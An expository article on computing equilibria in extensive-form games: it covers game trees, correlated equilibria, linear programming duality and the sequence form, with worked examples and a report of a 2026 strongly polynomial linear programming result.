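# Linear programming and polynomial-time computation of equilibria in general-sum extensive-form games

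## Game trees, equilibria and linear programs

An extensive-form game models a situation in which several players act in turn, sometimes with chance events in between and sometimes without seeing everything the others have done. Poker is the standard example, but bargaining rounds and job applications also fit. The model has the shape of a tree, and game theorists use it to study how the players will act if each pursues their own payoff. Their usual answer is an equilibrium, a way of playing from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has an equilibrium, and the main tool for computing one is the linear program (LP), the problem of maximizing a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Whether this method is fast enough depends on how far the players' interests conflict and on how the game is written down.

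### The tree

A game tree starts at a single node, the root, and branches until it reaches the leaves, where each player receives a payoff. Every non-leaf node belongs to a player or to chance. The branches from a player's node are the moves open to that player, and the branches from a chance node have fixed probabilities that all players know.

Game trees represent hidden information with information sets. An information set is a group of one player's nodes that offer the same moves and that the player cannot tell apart. A poker player knows their own cards and the bets so far, which identify the information set, but not the opponent's cards, which determine the actual node within it. In *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (2002), Bernhard von Stengel credits the idea to a 1953 paper by the mathematician Harold Kuhn.

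In 2008, von Stengel and the economist Françoise Forges published a small game in which a student applies to a professor. The student first picks a type, G (good) or B (bad), and then sends one of two signals, X or Y. The professor sees only the signal and accepts or refuses. If the professor accepts a student of type G, the student gets 4 and the professor 10. If the professor accepts a student of type B, the student gets 6 and the professor 0. If the professor refuses, the student gets 0 and the professor 6, whatever the type. There are no chance moves, and the signals don't affect the payoffs.

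The tree of this application game has eight leaves. The student moves at the root and again after G or after B. The professor moves at four nodes, which form two information sets, one containing the two nodes that follow X and the other the two that follow Y. The student wants acceptance, preferably as a B, while the professor wants to accept only a G.

Most of the theory also requires perfect recall, the condition that players never forget their own earlier moves and observations. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, define it by listing, for each node, the player's own information sets and moves in order on the path from the root. Perfect recall holds if this list is the same at all nodes of any one information set. The application game has perfect recall, since the professor moves only once and the student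 always knows which type they picked. A bridge partnership treated as a single player does not, because that player forgets one partner's hand when playing the other's.

### Plans, tables and sequences

A pure strategy, or plan, fixes a move at every information set of a player. The student has three information sets and so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans, but a student who picks G never has to choose a signal as a B, and vice versa. Dropping these unused instructions leaves four reduced plans, GX, GY, BX and BY. The professor also has four plans, since each combines one of two replies to X with one of two replies to Y. The game's normal form (here the reduced one) is a table with one row per plan of the student and one column per plan of the professor. Each cell gives the student's payoff first.

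| | accept both | accept X only | accept Y only | refuse both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GX | 4, 10 | 4, 10 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| GY | 4, 10 | 0, 6 | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| BX | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| BY | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

One can also describe a player by sequences. A sequence is the list of one player's own moves on the path from the root to some node. The student has seven: the empty sequence, G, B, GX, GY, BX and BY. The professor has five: the empty sequence, and accept or refuse after each signal. That makes twelve sequences, compared with eight reduced plans. Sequences never reduce the count in trees this small, but they do in larger ones. If the student has ten signals instead of two, the professor's plans increase from 4 to 1,024, because a plan must specify the reply to each signal in advance, while the professor's sequences increase only from 5 to 21.

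The number of plans can grow exponentially while the number of sequences grows only linearly. This happens, for example, when chance deals a player one of *k* cards and the player looks at it, then bets or folds. The player has 2^*k* plans but only 2*k* + 1 sequences, with two for each card plus the empty one. For *k* = 20, that makes 1,048,576 plans and 41 sequences. Reduced plans, which omit instructions for situations that the player's own earlier moves rule out, are just as numerous here because none of the player's moves rules out any card. Von Stengel's lecture slides *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* give the example of Kuhn's simplified poker game, which has 13 information sets and 8,192 plans. They also include a family of trees, with few moves per node and no part that can be solved separately, in which the number of reduced plans still grows exponentially in the square root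 of the number of nodes.

The number of sequences cannot grow in this way, because with perfect recall the last move of a sequence determines all the moves before it. A player therefore has one sequence per move plus the empty sequence, which is never more than the number of nodes in the tree. The sequence form relies on this bound and describes a game by sequences instead of plans.

### Randomizing

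Players often do best by being unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans, from which the player draws one plan before play. A behaviour strategy has a separate probability distribution over the actions at each information set, and the player draws an action on reaching that set. If a player sees one of 20 cards and then chooses between two actions, writing down a mixed strategy takes more than a million probabilities, while a behaviour strategy takes 20.

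Behaviour strategies are shorter to describe than mixed strategies, and Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by using them. For every mixed strategy, some behaviour strategy reaches each leaf with the same probability, whatever the opponents do. For example, a player might toss one coin before the deal, then bet with every card on heads and fold with every card on tails. Tossing the coin after seeing the card gives the same outcome probabilities, because the player holds only one card in each deal. The equivalence can fail without perfect recall. Suppose a player moves left or right twice and cannot remember the first move when making the second. A mixed strategy can choose left-left half the time and right-right the other half, but independent coin tosses would produce mismatched moves half the time.

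Behaviour strategies do not fit directly into a linear program, because they make expected payoffs contain products of one player's unknowns. For example, the probability that the student sends X as a G is the probability of picking G times the probability of then choosing X. The sequence form removes these products by taking the probability of each whole sequence as the unknown.

### Nash equilibrium

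A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. For two players, let the matrices *A* and *B* hold the payoffs of the row player and the column player, and let *x* and *y* be their mixed strategies. The expected payoffs are $x^\top A y$ and $x^\top B y$, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium if

$$x^\top A y \ge (Ay)_i \ \text{ for every row } i, \qquad x^\top B y \ge (x^\top B)_j \ \text{ for every column } j.$$

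To check for an equilibrium, we only need to consider deviations to single plans, because the expected payoff of a lottery over plans is an average of the plans' payoffs. In the application game, BX against "refuse both" is an equilibrium because the student gets 0 from every row and the professor would drop from 6 to 0 by accepting X. Both players prefer GX against "accept both", but it is not an equilibrium because the student can switch to BX and get 6 instead of 4.

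In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so *B* = −*A*. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, derives three properties of these games. All Nash equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, the set of equilibria is convex (the average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium), and a linear program finds an equilibrium. None of these properties is guaranteed in the application game, which is general-sum. Its payoffs add up to 14 in some leaves and 6 in others, so the players have shared interests as well as conflicting ones.

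A crossroads gives a plain example of what goes wrong. Two drivers arrive together, and each can stop or go.

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Go | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other stops. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/6, which makes the other indifferent between stopping and going. Both drivers then expect a payoff of 0, and they crash with probability 1/36. The payoffs differ across the equilibria. An even mixture of the two crash-free equilibria is not a Nash equilibrium, because the drivers cannot produce it by randomizing independently.

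### Correlated equilibrium of a payoff table

A traffic light produces that even mixture. Robert Aumann formalized this idea in 1974. A mediator draws one cell of the table from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player their own action in it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to follow the recommendation, given what it reveals about the others' recommendations and assuming that they follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium whose recommendations are independent. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) quotes the economist Roger Myerson's guess that most intelligent life elsewhere would have discovered correlated equilibrium before Nash equilibrium.

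Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the mediator draws row *i* and column *j*. A row player who hears *i* thinks column *j* has probability $p_{ij}$ divided by the total probability of row *i*. That division would spoil linearity, but the same divisor stands on both sides of the comparison between obeying and deviating, so it cancels. What remains is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,p_{ij} \ \ge\ \sum_j a_{i'j}\,p_{ij} \quad \text{for all rows } i \ne i',$$

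$$\sum_i b_{ij}\,p_{ij} \ \ge\ \sum_i b_{ij'}\,p_{ij} \quad \text{for all columns } j \ne j',$$

$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij} = 1, \qquad p_{ij} \ge 0.$$

The payoffs are given and the $p_{ij}$ are the only unknowns, so every line is linear. An *m* × *n* table has *mn* unknowns and *m*(*m* − 1) + *n*(*n* − 1) incentive constraints, so a 100 × 100 table has 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 incentive constraints. With *N* players who have *m* plans each, there are $m^N$ unknowns and *Nm*(*m* − 1) incentive constraints. If players must decide whether to deviate before they hear the recommendation, there is only one constraint for each player and alternative plan, and the solutions form the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria.

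In the crossroads game, the constraints reduce to four. Write SS for both stopping, SG and GS for one of each (the row driver's move first), and GG for both going. A driver who hears "stop" will obey if SS is at most five times as likely as the cell in which only the other driver goes, which gives $p_{SS} \le 5p_{SG}$ for the row driver and $p_{SS} \le 5p_{GS}$ for the column driver. A driver who hears "go" will obey if $p_{GS} \ge 5p_{GG}$ for the row driver and $p_{SG} \ge 5p_{GG}$ for the column driver. The traffic light satisfies all four constraints, and the mixed Nash equilibrium satisfies each with equality.

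### Linear programs and their duals

We can choose among the distributions that meet the constraints by adding a linear objective, which turns the system into a linear program. The usual objective is the sum of the payoffs. A planner could instead maximize the probability that both drivers stop. This probability can't be 1, because a driver who knew that the other would stop would go. The best the planner can do is recommend SS with probability 5/7 and SG and GS with probability 1/7 each.

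The proof that nothing beats 5/7 shows what a dual program is. Take the equation that the four probabilities sum to 1, multiplied by 5/7. Add $p_{SS} - 5p_{SG} \le 0$ and $p_{SS} - 5p_{GS} \le 0$, each multiplied by 1/7. The terms in $p_{SG}$ and $p_{GS}$ cancel, $p_{SS}$ ends up with coefficient 1, and $p_{GG}$ keeps a coefficient that is not negative. Hence $p_{SS} \le 5/7$. The search for multipliers that give the tightest bound of this sort is itself a linear program, the dual of the original. In general, if the original (the primal) is to maximize $c^\top y$ subject to $Ay \le b$ and $y \ge 0$, the dual is to minimize $x^\top b$ subject to $x^\top A \ge c^\top$ and $x \ge 0$, and

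$$c^\top y \ \le\ x^\top A y \ \le\ x^\top b$$

for every pair of feasible solutions. The duality theorem adds that if both programs have feasible solutions, their optimal values are equal. Every optimum therefore comes with a short proof of optimality.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a constant times a fixed power of the length of its input. Doubling the input multiplies a cubic running time by 8, but squares a running time of $2^n$. Leonid Khachiyan used the ellipsoid method to show that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time if the digits of the data count as part of the input. Whether the number of arithmetic steps must grow with those digits remained open until 24 November 2026, when the AI company OpenAI released an algorithm that avoids this growth. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai,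 2026) and *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) describe the result. Khachiyan's result was already enough to show that a correlated equilibrium of a payoff table, even one that is best for a given linear objective, can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the table.

### Hard problems

Finding the best Nash equilibrium from the same table seems to be much harder. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel, whom Roughgarden credits with the linear program for correlated equilibria, also proved that finding the Nash equilibrium with the largest payoff sum is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP problem, which is still unsolved according to The News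 International's *AI and P vs NP problem*, published at the end of November 2026.

The difficulty of finding a single Nash equilibrium needs a measure other than NP-hardness. NP-hard problems such as satisfying a logical formula are hard partly because some inputs have no solution, whereas a game always has an equilibrium. If one could translate formulas into games so that any equilibrium revealed whether the formula has a solution, an equilibrium would be a short, checkable proof of unsolvability for each unsolvable formula. Complexity theorists do not expect all unsolvable formulas to have such proofs.

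Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined a class of problems called PPAD in 1994. Its model problem has one point for each string of *n* bits, and two small circuits. Given a point, one circuit computes the next point on its line and the other computes the previous point. One given point has no predecessor, and the task is to find the end of the line that starts there, or an end of any other line. A solution exists because that line must end somewhere, but walking along it may take about $2^n$ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

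Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a table belongs to this class, because a method from the 1960s finds one by following such a line. The problem is also as hard as any other in the class, which makes it PPAD-complete. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this hardness for four players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon afterwards proved it for two. Roughgarden reports that finding a slightly inexact equilibrium is no easier if the permitted error shrinks like one over a power of the table's size. With three or more players, finding an exact equilibrium appears to be harder still.

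These guarantees may not hold for game trees, because the natural input is the tree and polynomial time means polynomial in its size. For example, in one card game, two players are each independently dealt one of 20 cards, and each bets or folds without seeing the other's card or move. The tree has 2,801 nodes, but the payoff table has $2^{20} \times 2^{20}$ cells, about 1.1 trillion, and the linear program for correlated equilibria has one unknown per cell. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the table can therefore take time exponential in the size of the tree.

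A better algorithm may avoid the table, and such algorithms exist for some kinds of equilibrium, for instance when the mediator reveals the recommendations move by move. But correlation does not always make equilibria easy to compute. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in October 2026 that even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard to compute as an explicit list of polynomially many outcomes in certain games where players choose points of a polyhedron instead of rows of a table. Game trees are a special case of games played on polyhedra, but the hardness proof does not cover them.

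## The linear program for zero-sum game trees, 1944–1996

One can find a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game tree with perfect recall by solving a linear program about as large as the tree, without writing down the payoff table. This program adapts an older one for zero-sum games given as tables. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, and George Dantzig devised the simplex method for linear programs in 1947. Von Neumann soon recognized that linear programming duality and his minimax theorem for zero-sum games were nearly equivalent.

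### Solving a payoff table

A zero-sum game needs only one payoff matrix *A*, which lists what the column player pays the row player. If the column player uses the mixed strategy *y*, the row player's plans earn the entries of *Ay* on average, and a best response earns the largest of them. The column player wants to make this largest entry as small as possible. That is a linear program with one extra unknown, *u*:

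$$\text{minimize } u \quad \text{subject to} \quad (Ay)_i \le u \ \text{ for every row } i, \qquad \sum_j y_j = 1, \qquad y \ge 0.$$

The row player wants to make the smallest column payment as large as possible:

$$\text{maximize } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad (x^\top A)_j \ge v \ \text{ for every column } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x \ge 0.$$

Each program is the dual of the other, so the smallest *u* equals the largest *v*. This number is the value of the game. The row player can guarantee at least this payoff, and the column player can prevent the row player from getting more, so neither gains by deviating and their optimal strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

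Here is a small table to try this on.

| | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| *U* | 10 | 20 |
| *V* | 15 | −5 |

If the column player chooses *p* with probability *y*, the row player earns 20 − 10*y* from *U* and 20*y* − 5 from *V*. The column player minimizes the larger of these by making them equal, at *y* = 5/6, where both are 35/3. If the row player chooses *U* with probability *x*, the column player loses 15 − 5*x* with *p* and 25*x* − 5 with *q*. The row player maximizes the smaller of these by making them equal, at *x* = 2/3, where both are again 35/3. The row player can therefore guarantee 35/3 and the column player can prevent any more, so both strategies are optimal.

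For a game tree, this program has one unknown for each plan of one player and one inequality for each plan of the other, so it can be exponentially larger than the tree. In Kuhn's simplified poker, chance deals each player one of three cards. Player 1 checks or bets, player 2 may answer a check with a check or a bet, and whoever faces a bet folds or calls. Player 1 has three plans for each card (bet, check and then fold, check and then call), so 3³ = 27 in all. Player 2 has two possible replies to a check and two to a bet, which gives four plans for each card and 4³ = 64 in all. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, contrasts this 27 × 64 table with the sequence form, in which each player has 12 sequences apart from the empty one.

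### Weights on sequences

Von Stengel's slides contain a tree on which one can follow the whole derivation. Player 2 makes the opening move there and has an easy choice, because the move *d* ends the game at a cost of 5 and player 1 can make every other opening cost at least as much. The game becomes more interesting if chance opens instead, with probability 1/5 each for *a*, *b* and *c* and 2/5 for *d*. Player 2 then pays player 1 as follows:

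- After *a*, player 1 chooses *L*, which ends the game with a payment of 5, or *R*. After *R*, player 2 chooses *p* or *q*, and player 1, who doesn't see that choice, chooses *U* or *V*. The payments are those in the table above.
- After *b* or *c*, player 1 chooses *C* or *D* without knowing which of the two chance picked. If it was *b*, the game ends there with a payment of 10 for *C* or 20 for *D*.
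- If it was *c*, player 2 now chooses *s* or *t* without having seen player 1's choice. The payments are 20 for *C* and *s*, 50 for *C* and *t*, 30 for *D* and *s*, and 15 for *D* and *t*.
- After *d*, the game ends with a payment of 5.

In this tree too, behaviour probabilities would bring products of one player's unknowns into the expected payment. Let $\beta_R$ and $\beta_U$ be player 1's probabilities for *R* and *U*, and $\beta_p$ player 2's probability for *p*. The leaf that follows *a*, *R*, *p* and *U* contributes

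$$\tfrac15 \cdot 10 \cdot \beta_R\,\beta_U\,\beta_p$$

to the expected payment, and the product $\beta_R\beta_U$ remains even if player 2's strategy stays fixed. Averaging shows the same difficulty. Suppose one strategy always plays *R* and *U*, and another plays neither. An even lottery between the two strategies plays *R* followed by *U* half the time. Averaging their behaviour probabilities gives 1/2 for *R* and 1/2 for *U*, and then the two moves occur together only a quarter of the time.

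The sequence form therefore makes the product itself the unknown. Give every sequence σ of player 1 a weight $x_\sigma$, the probability that player 1 makes all the moves in σ when the other player and chance allow it. In the example, $x_{RU}$ replaces $\beta_R\beta_U$. The vector of all these weights is a realization plan. Its entries cannot be arbitrary, since the probability of playing *R* has to split between *RU* and *RV*. For player 1 the rules are

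$$x_\varnothing = 1, \qquad x_L + x_R = x_\varnothing, \qquad x_{RU} + x_{RV} = x_R, \qquad x_C + x_D = x_\varnothing, \qquad x \ge 0.$$

The empty sequence has weight 1, and at every information set the weights of the continuations add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. This rule makes sense only with perfect recall. If a player could reach two nodes of one of their information sets through different moves of their own, no single sequence would lead there, so there would be no single weight to split.

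These equations describe randomized play exactly. Any pure plan satisfies them with weights of 0 and 1, so any lottery over plans satisfies them too. Conversely, one can turn any solution into a behaviour strategy by dividing. At an information set that the player reaches by the sequence σ, the probability of the move *c* is

$$\beta_c = \frac{x_{\sigma c}}{x_\sigma}.$$

If $x_\sigma = 0$, the player never gets there and can choose any probabilities. When we multiply these fractions along a path, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and the product is the weight of the whole sequence. This also proves Kuhn's theorem that behaviour strategies are as good as mixed ones. In the example where the player tosses one coin to decide whether to bet with every card or fold with every card, every nonempty sequence has weight 1/2, so the division gives a separate even toss for each card.

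With the sequences in the order ∅, *L*, *R*, *RU*, *RV*, *C*, *D*, player 1's rules take the form $Ex = e$, where

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad e = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Player 2's weights *y* obey $y_\varnothing = 1$, $y_p + y_q = y_\varnothing$ and $y_s + y_t = y_\varnothing$, or $Fy = f$ for short.

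The payments go into a matrix *A* with one row for each sequence of player 1 and one column for each sequence of player 2. Every leaf belongs to one pair of sequences and adds its payment, times the probability of the chance moves on the way to it, to that pair's entry.

| | ∅ | *p* | *q* | *s* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 2 | | | | |
| *L* | 1 | | | | |
| *R* | | | | | |
| *RU* | | 2 | 4 | | |
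| *RV* | | 3 | −1 | | |
| *C* | 2 | | | 4 | 10 |
| *D* | 4 | | | 6 | 3 |

The 2 in the top left corner, for instance, is 2/5 times the payment of 5 after *d*. Blank cells are zeros, and in larger games nearly all cells are blank, because there are at most as many nonzero entries as leaves. The expected payment is $x^\top A y$, which is linear in each player's weights when the other's are fixed.

### The best response and its dual

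If player 2's weights *y* are fixed, player 1's best response solves a linear program:

$$\text{maximize } x^\top (Ay) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ex = e, \quad x \ge 0.$$

Player 2 wants to choose *y* so that this maximum is as small as possible. One can't simply add *y* to the unknowns, since the objective would then contain products of *x* and *y*. The dual program has the same optimal value and does not contain *x*:

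$$\text{minimize } e^\top u \quad \text{subject to} \quad E^\top u \ge Ay.$$

It has one unknown $u_h$ for each information set *h* of player 1, and one more, $u_0$, for the equation $x_\varnothing = 1$. Since *e* is zero apart from its first entry, the objective is just $u_0$. Each inequality belongs to a sequence. For a sequence σ whose last move is at *h*, the inequality is

$$u_h \ \ge\ (Ay)_\sigma + \sum_{h'} u_{h'},$$

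where the sum runs over the information sets *h′* that player 1 can reach next after σ. So $u_h$ is at least what any move at *h* can bring in, both directly and through player 1's later decisions. Minimizing pushes $u_h$ down to the best of those amounts wherever it affects the total. The dual therefore computes player 1's best response from the leaves back to the root, with each payment multiplied by the probability that chance and player 2 allow it.

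In the dual, *y* appears only in *Ay* and never multiplies another unknown. Player 2 can therefore treat *y* as a variable, and the two levels of optimization become one linear program:

$$\text{minimize } e^\top u \quad \text{subject to} \quad E^\top u - Ay \ge 0, \quad Fy = f, \quad y \ge 0.$$

Farina derives the program for player 1 in the same way. Player 1 wants to maximize the minimum of $x^\top A y$ over *y*, and replacing the inner minimization by its dual gives

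$$\text{maximize } f^\top v \quad \text{subject to} \quad F^\top v \le A^\top x, \quad Ex = e, \quad x \ge 0.$$

The two players' programs are duals of each other, as they are for a payoff table, so their optimal values are equal. An optimal *x* and an optimal *y* together form a Nash equilibrium. The payoff table is the special case in which *E* and *F* are each a single row of ones.

### A game solved by hand

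In the example, player 2 minimizes $u_0$. Call the other unknowns $u_{LR}$, $u_{UV}$ and $u_{CD}$ after the moves available at player 1's three information sets. The inequalities, one for each of player 1's seven sequences, are

$$\begin{aligned}
u_0 &\ge 2 + u_{LR} + u_{CD},\\
u_{LR} &\ge 1, & u_{LR} &\ge u_{UV},\\
u_{UV} &\ge 2y_p + 4y_q, & u_{UV} &\ge 3y_p - y_q,\\
u_{CD} &\ge 2 + 4y_s + 10y_t, & u_{CD} &\ge 4 + 6y_s + 3y_t.
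\end{aligned}$$

Start with the choice between *p* and *q*. Since $y_q = 1 - y_p$, the two bounds on $u_{UV}$ are $4 - 2y_p$ and $4y_p - 1$. They meet at $y_p = 5/6$, where $u_{UV} = 7/3$. This is more than the 1 that *L* would bring, so $u_{LR} = 7/3$ as well. The bounds on $u_{CD}$ are $12 - 6y_s$ and $7 + 3y_s$, which meet at $y_s = 5/9$ and give $u_{CD} = 26/3$. Then

$$u_0 = 2 + \tfrac73 + \tfrac{26}{3} = 13.$$

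Player 1's program confirms the result. Its unknowns besides *x* are $v_0$, $v_{pq}$ and $v_{st}$, and player 1 maximizes $v_0$ subject to the rules for *x* and

$$\begin{aligned}
v_0 &\le 2 + x_L + 2x_C + 4x_D + v_{pq} + v_{st},\\
v_{pq} &\le 2x_{RU} + 3x_{RV}, & v_{pq} &\le 4x_{RU} - x_{RV},\\
v_{st} &\le 4x_C + 6x_D, & v_{st} &\le 10x_C + 3x_D.
\end{aligned}$$

With $x_R = 1$, $x_{RU} = 2/3$, $x_{RV} = 1/3$, $x_C = 1/3$ and $x_D = 2/3$, both bounds on $v_{pq}$ are 7/3 and both bounds on $v_{st}$ are 16/3, so $v_0$ can be as large as 2 + 10/3 + 7/3 + 16/3 = 13. Player 1 can guarantee 13 and player 2 can prevent player 1 from getting more, so the value of the game is 13.

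To play the solution, player 1 chooses *R* after *a*, then *U* with probability $x_{RU}/x_R = 2/3$, and chooses *C* with probability 1/3 after *b* or *c*. Player 2 plays *p* with probability 5/6 and *s* with probability 5/9. An optimal pair of solutions also satisfies complementary slackness, which means that a sequence can have positive weight only if its inequality holds with equality. Here the inequality for *L* is strict, because $u_{LR} = 7/3$ exceeds 1, so *L* must have weight 0.

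The part of the tree after *a* and *R* has the same probabilities as the small table, because both players know they are in it. If the part after *c* were a separate game, player 2 would choose *s* with probability 7/9. But player 1 can't distinguish *c* from *b*, and the move *D* has a payoff 10 higher than *C* after *b*. Player 2 therefore has to play *t* more often, to make *C* more attractive after *c*. The linear program handles such links between parts of the tree without special treatment.

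The program doesn't ensure sensible play in parts of the tree that the equilibrium never reaches. If the payment for *L* is raised from 5 to 20, for example, player 1 always plays *L*, and every value of $y_p$ between 0 and 1 is optimal for player 2, including the one at which player 2 always plays *q*. If player 2 does so and player 1 chooses *R* by mistake, followed by *U*, player 2 pays 20, but could have limited the expected payment to 35/3. The solution is still a Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed.

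### One program, several discoveries

Abraham Charnes used the same dualizing step in 1953, before it was applied to game trees, to solve matrix games with additional linear constraints on the players' mixed strategies. In *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, a three-page paper in a Soviet journal, Romanovsky (1962) observed that a game tree with perfect recall ("complete memory") is such a constrained game. Elena Yanovskaya relaxed the recall condition in 1970. Game theorists who wrote in English overlooked both papers for decades, and the Russian index Math-Net.Ru lists only one article that cites Romanovsky's.

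In 1988, Reinhard Selten used realization weights in work on evolutionary stability because they make payoffs linear, but he had no algorithm in mind. In 1992, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo published the first polynomial-time method to appear in English. They gave weights to one player's sequences and kept complete plans for the other. Their program maximizes *v* over player 1's realization plans *x*, with one inequality for each plan of player 2 requiring that *x* earn at least *v* against that plan. The program has few unknowns but can have exponentially many inequalities.

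The ellipsoid method can solve a program like this without listing the inequalities. It keeps an ellipsoid that must contain a solution if one exists, and tests the centre. If the centre violates an inequality, the method cuts away the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. Each round needs only a separation oracle, a procedure that finds one violated inequality or confirms that there is none. In Koller and Megiddo's program, one pass over the tree does this by finding player 2's best response to *x*. If player 1 earns less than *v* against that response, the inequality for that response fails. Otherwise, all the inequalities hold.

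This settled the theoretical question, but the ellipsoid method is slow in practice. Von Stengel gave weights to the sequences of both players, first in a 1993 report and then in a journal article. *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) presents the sequence form as a replacement for the normal form with "linear instead of exponential complexity". With both players in sequence form, the exponential list of inequalities disappears, and any ordinary linear programming solver can solve the program. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel presented this version to computer scientists in 1994, together with a linear complementarity problem that extends it to general-sum games.

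### Players who forget

Koller and Megiddo also proved that without perfect recall, even deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, and the problem becomes harder still if neither player has perfect recall.

A game with one active player shows where the difficulty comes from. The game is built from a logical formula made of clauses, such as "*A* or not *B* or *C*", all of which must be true. Chance picks a clause and shows it to the player, who selects one of its terms. The player then forgets everything except the term's variable, declares that variable true or false, and wins if the declaration makes the selected term true. All the nodes at which the player declares *B* form one information set, so the declarations amount to a single assignment of true and false to the variables. The player can win for certain only if this assignment satisfies every clause. The tree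 is not much larger than the formula, so a fast algorithm for such games would also quickly decide whether a formula can be satisfied.

When a player forgets earlier moves, the best behaviour strategy can also require irrational probabilities. In a variant of the earlier example, player 2 secretly picks "left" or "right" as a target, and player 1 then moves left or right twice, forgetting the first move before making the second. Player 1 gets 2 for moving left twice if the target is "left", 1 for moving right twice if it is "right", and 0 otherwise. The best behaviour strategy moves left with the irrational probability √2 − 1 each time and guarantees an expected payoff of about 0.34. A lottery over complete plans, with left-left at 1/3 and right-right at 2/3, guarantees 2/3. A linear program with whole-number data has a rational optimal solution if it has any, so no such program can have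 this behaviour strategy as its only optimum.

### What polynomial time means here

The combined program has one unknown for each sequence of player 2, one for each information set of player 1, and one extra. It has one inequality for each sequence of player 1, one equation for each information set of player 2, and one extra equation. In the game where two players each see one of 20 cards and then bet or fold, the program has 62 unknowns, 41 inequalities and 21 equations. Its payoff matrix has 1,600 entries, one for each leaf, whereas the table has 1.1 trillion cells. In general, the program's size grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

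The polynomial running time follows from this bound and Khachiyan's theorem on linear programs, in which the input size includes the number of digits in the data. In a game tree, the data are the payoffs and the chance probabilities. An entry of *A* can have many digits even if every number in the tree is short, since it includes the product of all the chance probabilities along a path. Ten coin tosses in a row, for example, produce the factor 1/1,024. But a product has at most about as many digits as its factors combined, so the entries remain short enough for the theorem to apply.

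Huiberts explains that longer numbers make the ellipsoid method perform more operations and make each operation slower. Two trees of the same shape could therefore need very different numbers of steps if one has payoffs such as 10 and 20 and the other has payoffs with a hundred digits. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of basic operations it performs, such as additions, multiplications and comparisons, is bounded by a polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, regardless of their length, and if its memory use is also polynomial.

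Researchers had looked for a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming for more than 40 years. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (October 2026) still described the general question as open. It traces the notion back to Megiddo, who in 1983 called such algorithms "genuinely polynomial" and found one for systems with at most two variables in each inequality. In 1986 Éva Tardos found a method that is strongly polynomial if the entries of the constraint matrix are small. Path-following methods approach the optimum through the interior of the feasible region, and there are families of linear programs on which none of them is strongly polynomial.

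Tardos's result already covered part of the problem for game trees. It applies to the best-response program, where the constraint matrix *E* contains only 0, 1 and −1 and the payoffs appear only in the objective. In the combined program, the payoff matrix *A* is among the constraints. Multiplying *A* by a common denominator makes its rational entries whole numbers, so the result also applies to games like Kuhn's poker, with small stakes and a handful of equally likely deals. It doesn't cover trees whose payoffs have very many digits, or trees with long runs of chance moves, since a hundred coin tosses in a row would require a denominator of 2¹⁰⁰.

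### The results of November 2026

OpenAI's algorithm of 24 November 2026 closes this gap. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the algorithm uses no randomness and that the proof checker Lean has verified the key claims of the paper presenting it. The result answers the ninth question on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of great open problems.

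For zero-sum trees with perfect recall, the number of arithmetic steps needed to find an equilibrium therefore now has a bound that is polynomial in the number of nodes alone, whatever the payoffs and chance probabilities. The bound holds even for payoffs such as √2, provided that the machine can calculate with them exactly. The new algorithm still needs the sequence form, because its running time is polynomial in the size of the linear program, and the normal form's program is exponentially large. The bound does not remove the practical obstacle, which is the time and memory that solvers need on very large trees.

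Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm from the same period for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Players in these games see everything, but play can return to an earlier position, so there may be no last move from which to reason backwards. In contrast, a single pass from the leaves to the root solves a finite tree with perfect information.

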